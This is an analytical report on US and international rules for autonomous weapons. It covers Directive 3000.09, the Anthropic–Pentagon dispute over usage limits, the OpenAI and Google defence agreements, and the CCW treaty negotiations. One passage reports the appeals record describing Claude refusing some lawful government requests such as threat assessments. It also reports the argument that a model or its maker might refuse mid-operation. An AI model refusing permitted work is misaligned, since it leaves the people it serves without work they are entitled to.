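The Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person in the loop, though many people believe that American policy does one or the other. The Washington think tank CSIS corrected the same mistake about the 2012 version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The phrase "human in the loop" appears in neither version.

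Designers must make sure that the people who command or operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. An operator might do this by approving each target, or a commander might choose the type of target, the area and the hours, and then let the weapon search. The wording has not changed since 2012, and CNAS (2023) calls it a centrepiece of the American position at the UN.

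Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive is unclear about what an "appropriate level" of human judgement is and who will determine it. The directive does not define the term, but it does require particular officials to check that a weapon allows such judgement, and it gives other people duties too.

| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Under secretary for policy, and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding |
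| Under secretary for research and engineering | Approve it before formal development, and oversee standards for testing during development |
| Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Approve it before fielding |
| Director of operational test and evaluation | Judge whether weapons under the director's oversight met the standards in realistic conditions |
| Heads of the armed services, Special Operations Command and defence agencies | Design and test the weapon, obtain legal reviews, and certify that operators have the necessary training |
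| Combatant commanders, who run US operations in the field | Use the weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval |

Before formal development, the three reviewers must verify that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends or, if it can't, will stop or request operator input. They must also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that plans for realistic testing exist, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, tests must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The army also needs a way to notice when changes in the surroundings or the data could make the weapon fail.

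The US Army would need both approvals for the munition in the earlier example, which searches fields for rocket launchers. It would probably need both again to use the munition later against lorries near towns, because an approval does not cover substantially different targets or environments.

The reviewers have a lot of discretion, because the directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but gives no figure. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. An official who learned that a munition mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones could not look up whether that rate was acceptable.

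### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

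A ship's Phalanx gun is exempt from senior approval because it defends a crewed platform. None of the four exemptions covers autonomous weapons that target people, so these need senior approval. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", if one of the four reviewing officials asks. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. It does not let the deputy secretary waive the law of war or the separate section on testing.

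The policy does not apply to cyber weapons, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not bind the police or the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### Has the policy changed?

The 2023 text was still the latest public version in early December 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The memorandum also calls for reliable and controllable AI, but it does not repeat the phrase about human judgment over the use of force. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks this could signal a major change, but the memorandum alone does not show what would change.

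Officials have described stricter human control than the directive requires. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military said that it used advanced AI tools but that humans made the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). In June, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. These statements describe current practice, which a new secretary could change without violating the directive. The June statement is also hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Phalanx and Patriot, unless the official did not count their older software as AI.

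The same official was responding to a Bloomberg story about a revision of US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April but has not published. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reproduces the story. The revision describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and warns that faster wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but supplies none. The doctrine does not amend Directive 3000.09, so a completely autonomous weapon would still need the two reviews or a waiver, but it suggests that planners expect to seek approval for some.

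Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has meanwhile sped up approvals for counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo he signed on 28 September calls for lawyers to finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. An official who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to a task force. The memo does not change the rules for using these weapons. But many of them are probably exempt from senior review, so the legal review matters more for them than for other autonomous weapons.

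Two days later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). He wants it to have "service-like authorities", so it might develop weapons and help to use them. An updated directive would need to make clear who in the new command is responsible for testing.

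### Other armed forces

Britain comes closest to the American approach. Its Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It also said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". A 2024 directive on dependable AI requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for how they use AI, so Britain, like America, gives the job to identifiable people. How much the promise not to develop "fully autonomous" weapons covers depends on what the ministry means by the term, and its view of Phalanx suggests a narrow meaning.

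China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine do not appear to have published anything comparable about who must approve an autonomous weapon. Chinese diplomats have described a category of "unacceptable" weapons, but they define it so narrowly that it may not restrict anything the Chinese army wants. For instance, a weapon in this category must be impossible to stop once it starts. Russia accepts that people should keep control but wants each state to decide how. The Israeli army's public statements mainly concern software that recommends targets. Ukraine's Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in 2023 that fully autonomous attack drones were a logical next step.

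Known practice only loosely matches these positions. Israel's Harpy and Russia's V2U can reportedly find their own targets, while Ukrainian pilots still mostly choose theirs. The Israeli and Russian armies have not published a rule on what an officer must check before releasing such a weapon. They may have internal ones, but outsiders cannot tell what those require.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

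The American AI company Anthropic has supplied its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its military contracts allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a security risk, and it gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

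That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would label it a supply-chain risk to national security, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

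Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In early March the department formalised its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under two statutes. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department had also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. The dispute was therefore about who could rule out such uses rather than about a particular weapon.

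Anthropic sued in two courts, because each statute has its own appeal route, and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. She noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

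On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. That law covers "any person" who could disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the technology, as PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

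Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November because it sees no broadly significant legal question in the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the full court had not yet decided, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would take the case. Until a court rules otherwise, the designation that the Washington court upheld keeps Claude out of the Pentagon work it covers. Neither court had to decide whether language models are reliable enough to select targets.

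### What OpenAI and Google accept

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of Anthropic's deadline, and published part of it. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It prohibits using them to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require anyone to approve each target, this clause may add little further restriction once a weapon has passed its reviews.

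OpenAI relies partly on technical limits. It said that it would supply its models only through the cloud, so they would not run on a weapon, and that it would keep control of its safety software. The cloud restriction would be an obstacle for a drone that has to work under jamming, but less of one for a drone with a good link. OpenAI's control of the safety software may conflict with the June memorandum, whose aim is that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on.

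In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. In April 2026, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. The reported contract says the models are not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. If the report is accurate, the sentence about weapons is closer to a statement of intent than a restriction.

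### Should a supplier be able to restrict lawful use?

The Pentagon mainly argues that commanders have to know whether their software will work. If a model might refuse a lawful task, or its maker might object halfway through an operation, soldiers could die. According to PJ Media, the appeals record describes Claude refusing some government requests, including ones about threat assessments. Another argument appeals to democracy, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a crucial supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

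Anthropic replied that it did not want that kind of control. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Amodei said the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. The California court found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its policy.

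Anthropic also argued that it knows best how its models fail. That knowledge is a good reason for a supplier to warn the army, which American contractors already have a legal incentive to do, but it does not by itself justify prohibiting a use. An aircraft maker can tell an air force the maximum safe load without forbidding it to take off with more. A better reason for a prohibition is that a company should not have to help with something it considers wrong, as long as it makes its terms clear before the army comes to depend on the product.

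The two sides are closer than their language suggests, since both accept that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere and that a company may decline to sell. They disagree about whether a company may sell with limits, and whether the government may punish it beyond ending the contract. Limits that both parties agree before delivery seem acceptable, because commanders can plan around them. A hidden power to switch off software during a battle would be much harder to defend. Hegseth's attempt to ban a company from unrelated business with every defence contractor went well beyond protecting commanders from uncertainty.

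Supplier limits are a weak safeguard. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI's agreement soon showed that he was right. A country that wants to keep people in control of its weapons can't rely on every capable company to refuse.

The June memorandum makes refusing more costly. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads this as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is less explicit. It is directed at companies' ability to prevent the use of a system, and it is unclear whether this includes a contract clause that a company has no technical means of enforcing.

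### Who checks?

The Pentagon mostly reviews its own autonomous weapons. The officials who approve them work for the department that wants them, as do the lawyers and testers. This lets reviewers see classified test results and stop a project early. But the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is internal policy. If an under secretary skipped a review, that alone would not allow a civilian injured by a badly tested weapon to sue.

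Congress requires the defence secretary to notify its defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and to report regularly on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons. The public learns much less. In November 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the department was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment. Reviewers are not publicly known to have refused any weapon under the directive, nor is the department known to have punished anyone for evading it. Reviewers may have rejected weapons in secret, developers may avoid submitting any that would fail, or the reviews may seldom stop anything.

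The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, provides the best recent evidence about compliance. It surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment. The office that helps teach staff the principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

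The survey covered only ten projects, some at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. The survey also did not test compliance with Directive 3000.09. Still, the directive requires a plan for monitoring autonomous weapons after they are fielded, and an official who does not know whether monitoring will happen is unlikely to notice when a weapon begins to make mistakes.

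## What have states agreed, and what still divides them?

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. A treaty would be harder to abandon than a defence ministry's directive, which the ministry can rewrite, or a contract with an AI company, which binds only the two sides that signed it. States agree that people remain responsible for what these weapons do, and that lawful use requires control and human judgement. They disagree about whether this requires anything beyond the existing law of war.

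### The 2019 guiding principles

In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles that the GGE had drawn up. The first is that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons. The second is that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use them, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that states should consider this throughout a weapon's life. Other principles are that there should be a responsible human chain of command, that states should conduct legal reviews, and that the machines should not be treated as if they were people. The United States helped to draft the principles and has cited them ever since, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

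States could agree on the second principle because it makes a person responsible for a strike without specifying what that person must know, decide or be able to stop. A government could release a weapon that nobody supervises and still comply with the principle, as long as a commander would be held responsible for the result.

In 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group met for 30 days over three years, working from a draft that its Dutch Chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

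### The December draft

The draft that the CCW GGE on LAWS had reached by 18 December 2025 would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that nobody can use in compliance with IHL. It would also have prohibited any use in which the attacker cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires. Both prohibitions largely restate existing law, but the second applies it to weapons that find their own targets. For example, a crew that released such a weapon over a town it had never observed would struggle to show that it had anticipated what the weapon would hit.

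For lawful weapons, the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to achieve it. A person should assess the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's intervention. It should be possible to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should disable or destroy itself.

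The part on responsibility repeated the second guiding principle and added duties for states. States would have to use the weapons within a responsible chain of command and be able to investigate possible violations of IHL effectively. They should also train their personnel and give them controls they can understand.

### What the final report cut

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report keeps the draft's main structure, with prohibitions, a requirement of control and a part on accountability. But Austria complained a week later that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the countries that weakened the text.

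| | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular IHL | IHL, or the law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them | Removed |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States shall refrain | Removed |
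| Design and development | Must take the prohibitions and measures into account | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Not named, but added by July 2026 | Removed |
| Limit to military objects | Included | Removed by July 2026 and apparently not restored |

The day before adoption, the Chair deleted the paragraph on making and transferring weapons and left the matter to possible future negotiations. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. The report therefore prohibits using an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with IHL, but not building or selling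 one.

Predictability and explainability appeared in the July text but were soon removed. In August, the ICRC called the July wording essential, because users can't limit the effects of a weapon they can't predict. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in IHL. The report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, which good testing might achieve. But testing may show that software finds army lorries without revealing that it identifies them by their canvas covers, the kind of detail an explainability requirement would have exposed.

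The effect of the change in applicable law is less clear. Human Rights Watch says the reference was narrowed from all international law to IHL alone, while the Chair's summary refers to international law applicable in armed conflict, which is somewhat broader. Israel argued that the December wording risked importing obligations from other bodies of law. Bangladesh defended that wording, arguing that some of those obligations, such as human rights duties, may apply to the use of these weapons anyway. If Bangladesh is right, the report cannot remove those obligations, but it gives commanders less reason to consider them.

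Some points were left unfinished. The December draft asked states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets. France and the United States both listed such reviews among the subjects needing more work. The Chair also shortened a paragraph near the end, probably the one on investigations, to avoid interfering in states' internal matters.

### Whose control?

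The change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" reflects a substantive dispute. According to another United Nations transcript, Israel objected that the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over the weapon while it operates. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use may require. On this view, software that keeps a munition within a valley is a control even though nobody operates it, and the human contribution is the judgement used to set that limit.

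Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human, and Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns. Greece accepted the new word order because the paragraph specified that people exercise the control. The paragraph allows them to do so "directly or indirectly", but Bangladesh feared that this phrase would let human involvement become merely remote or procedural.

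On this point, the ICRC's position is closer to Israel's than campaign slogans suggest. It told the group that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. Singapore gave a good reason for not requiring direct control. When missiles are seconds away, nobody can intervene meaningfully while an air-defence system is operating.

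States still disagree about the measures meant to provide control. The ICRC considers all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, though their details will vary. It argues that they are already a minimum, since they set no maximum area or search time. Canada does not regard them as existing obligations, or as obligations that must all be met together. If a crew cannot call back a munition after launch, the ICRC would ask for a way to deactivate it, such as a timer, as well as limits on its area and targets. In Canada's view, a commander could conclude that the circumstances made one of these unnecessary.

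Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 is made, went further than Canada. It joined the consensus but accepted no new restrictions. Before the adoption, it stated that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control at every phase, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye takes "must" throughout the text to mean only duties that each state already has. Because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, it does not accept that the paragraph on legal reviews obliges it to follow the Protocol's rule.

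Türkiye also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. A week later, Austria called the same text the basis for negotiating one. Both could support the report because consensus in the CCW requires only that nobody formally objects, so states can interpret the same words differently. A post on the Lieber Institute's blog concludes that the report does little more than reiterate existing IHL. That is largely true, though diplomats can now argue over agreed paragraphs rather than competing proposals.

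### The United States, Russia and China

According to the Lieber Institute, the United States gives three main reasons for resisting new rules. It argues that IHL already requires human judgement in distinction, proportionality and precautions, that fixed standards could handicap armed forces against enemies who ignore them, and that commanders, operators and those who approve a weapon are already accountable for it. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. In September it accepted "control and human judgment" and praised the paragraphs that explain the phrase.

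The United States and the ICRC disagree about what existing law requires, which weakens the first reason. A treaty could settle the question, and the United States would give up little if its own reading prevailed. The second reason is stronger, but it applies mainly to limits that one side adopts alone. A treaty would bind every state that joined, although an enemy might stay out or cheat, and cheating in software is hard to detect.

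Russia opposes any new prohibitions. It accepts that human control is important for complying with IHL, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia also told the September preparatory meeting that discussing the subject outside the CCW would be counterproductive. Keeping the talks in the CCW benefits Russia because the consensus rule there gives it a veto.

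China supports a binding treaty in principle, but only "when conditions are ripe", which means after states agree on definitions and scope. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) sets out five features that, in a 2022 Chinese paper, together make a weapon unacceptable:

- It is lethal.
- It is fully autonomous, so nobody can intervene while it carries out its task.
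- Nobody can terminate it once it starts.
- Its effects are indiscriminate.
- It evolves in ways that people do not control.

The proposed ban would cover only weapons with all five features. It would not cover a munition that attacks any warm vehicle in a city if an operator could switch the munition off. Since IHL already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, the ban would cover almost nothing that is lawful to use now. It might still stop states from developing weapons with all five features, but few armies would want one.

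### The states that want a treaty

Support for negotiations has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. In August 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, and by the end of the September session there were 76. Of the 76, 70 are parties to the CCW, about 55% of its 128 members.

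Their reasons partly overlap. Austria wants to prevent differing national interpretations. Panama argues that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon breaks the law. Switzerland prefers a binding instrument that clearly prohibits some weapons and regulates others, but would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments.

Other states want more discussion first. India warned against stigmatising new technology and noted that states face different security situations. It proposed that governments use the group to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. The United States also wanted states to share their practices voluntarily, and suggested subgroups for legal and technical questions. These exchanges would be useful even to supporters of a treaty, because few governments publish how they review such weapons. However,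 the exchanges would not oblige any state to change its practices.

### Should states ban autonomous weapons that target people?

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions to any treaty, one of which would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These are unlikely to become civilian objects before a munition finds them.

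The other addition is a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted words closely follow the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines.

The ICRC's main practical reason is that it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, both on civilians and on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also expects the weapons to spread to criminals, armed groups and police forces, which are generally allowed to use lethal force only as a last resort. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds argues on moral grounds that better technology cannot fix the problem of an algorithm making life-and-death decisions.

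One objection to the ban is that IHL already prohibits attacks on civilians, the wounded and soldiers who surrender, so the ban would make a difference mainly where using the weapon would otherwise be lawful. Suppose civilians left a stretch of front line a year ago, and everyone who crosses it now carries a rifle. An army might reasonably ask why it may use artillery there but not a drone that recognises soldiers. The ICRC can answer that even there, a soldier might drop his rifle and raise his hands. An artillery crew cannot see him do this, but a drone close enough to identify him as a soldier could send the image to a human operator, who would see him surrendering.

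Ronald Arkin's humanitarian argument is another objection to a permanent ban. If machines ever recognised surrender better than soldiers do, a ban would lead to avoidable deaths. Peter Asaro replies that the same software could advise a person. That would limit the avoidable deaths mainly to places where the weapon has no working link to its operator. An army facing heavy jamming would probably resist the ban mainly because it could not rely on that link.

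States could also evade the ban by giving a weapon a target profile that represents an object, when its purpose is to kill the person beside it. A munition might look for motorcycles, which soldiers use to cross open ground, or home in on the radios they carry. The ban would therefore work better alongside the ICRC's other proposal, and vice versa, than either would alone. The other proposal would limit targets to military objectives by nature, which would exclude an ordinary motorcycle, though a military radio is harder to exclude.

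Compliance with a ban would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count and destroy anti-personnel mines, but a software update could turn a drone that recognises lorries into one that recognises people. Almost any rule on autonomy has this problem, so a ban would depend heavily on armies' own lawyers and on evidence from past strikes. Criminals do not obey treaties, which also weakens the argument that a ban would limit proliferation, but a ban could still reduce the supply of ready-made weapons that they might steal or buy.

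On balance, the case for a ban is persuasive as long as no army has publicly shown that its weapons can reliably recognise surrender. Because this reason depends on what the technology can do, it supports a ban that states would review after some years, and only the moral argument supports a permanent one.

### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has no veto, and its resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed easily. In December 2024, 166 states voted for one such resolution, 15 abstained, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, according to the American Society of International Law. A year later, the Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions.

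The vote totals barely changed, but the United States joined the opponents. In November 2025 it voted against the draft in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, while China abstained. In October 2026 the committee called for negotiations by 163 votes, up from 156 the year before. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

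These resolutions are not binding, and a vote for one is a weaker commitment than it may seem. More than twice as many states backed the October resolution as had said they were ready to negotiate on the GGE's text.

### The November mandate

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of the year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Russia delayed the meeting on the first day by objecting to its agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026).

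Delegates announced a compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has two years to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said afterwards that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

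Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". It goes further than earlier ones. In 2021, according to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations, and the parties agreed only to "elaborate" possible measures during ten days of meetings. The 2023 mandate was for elements of an instrument, and the new one is for the instrument itself. But the same states, under the same decision-making rule, still have to settle the main dispute, which is whether the result should be legally binding.

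Under that rule, any of the 128 parties can block a decision. Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says this makes a weak agreement likely. A government that accepted the November mandate can still refuse a binding text in 2028. It would not need a veto to avoid being bound, because each CCW protocol applies only to states that accept it. But a veto would also prevent other states from setting a standard in the CCW's name that would embarrass those outside it.

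Consensus has the advantage of keeping the countries that make many of these weapons in the talks. Any limit that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all accepted would affect far more weapons than a stricter one that they ignored.

### A treaty outside the CCW

States frustrated by the veto could negotiate in another forum. Human Rights Watch's *Alternative Processes for Negotiating a Killer Robots Treaty* (2022) recommends using earlier humanitarian disarmament treaties as a model. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions in independent processes, without needing the consent of the main military powers. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote.

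Panama has suggested looking at a route within the CCW. Article 8 lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, and 70 of them already support negotiations. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same way that states adopted the convention in 1980, which was by consensus, so a single state might still be able to block it.

Moving the talks out of the CCW would divide the states that support new rules. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September that moving the talks to a separate forum could deepen divisions. South Korea and India also worry about fragmentation. A treaty negotiated elsewhere would probably begin without the United States, Russia and Israel, so it would not directly restrict the Harpy, the V2U or most American weapons.

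A treaty on autonomous weapons could still influence states that do not join it. A party might refuse to buy such weapons or to let an ally use them from its territory, and manufacturers would lose some customers. The mine ban affected countries that never joined in similar ways, but such commitments can be fragile. In 2025 five members that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) gave notice that they were leaving it. Countries that expect to fight Russia might be just as reluctant to give up a drone that can attack soldiers after the enemy has jammed its radio link.
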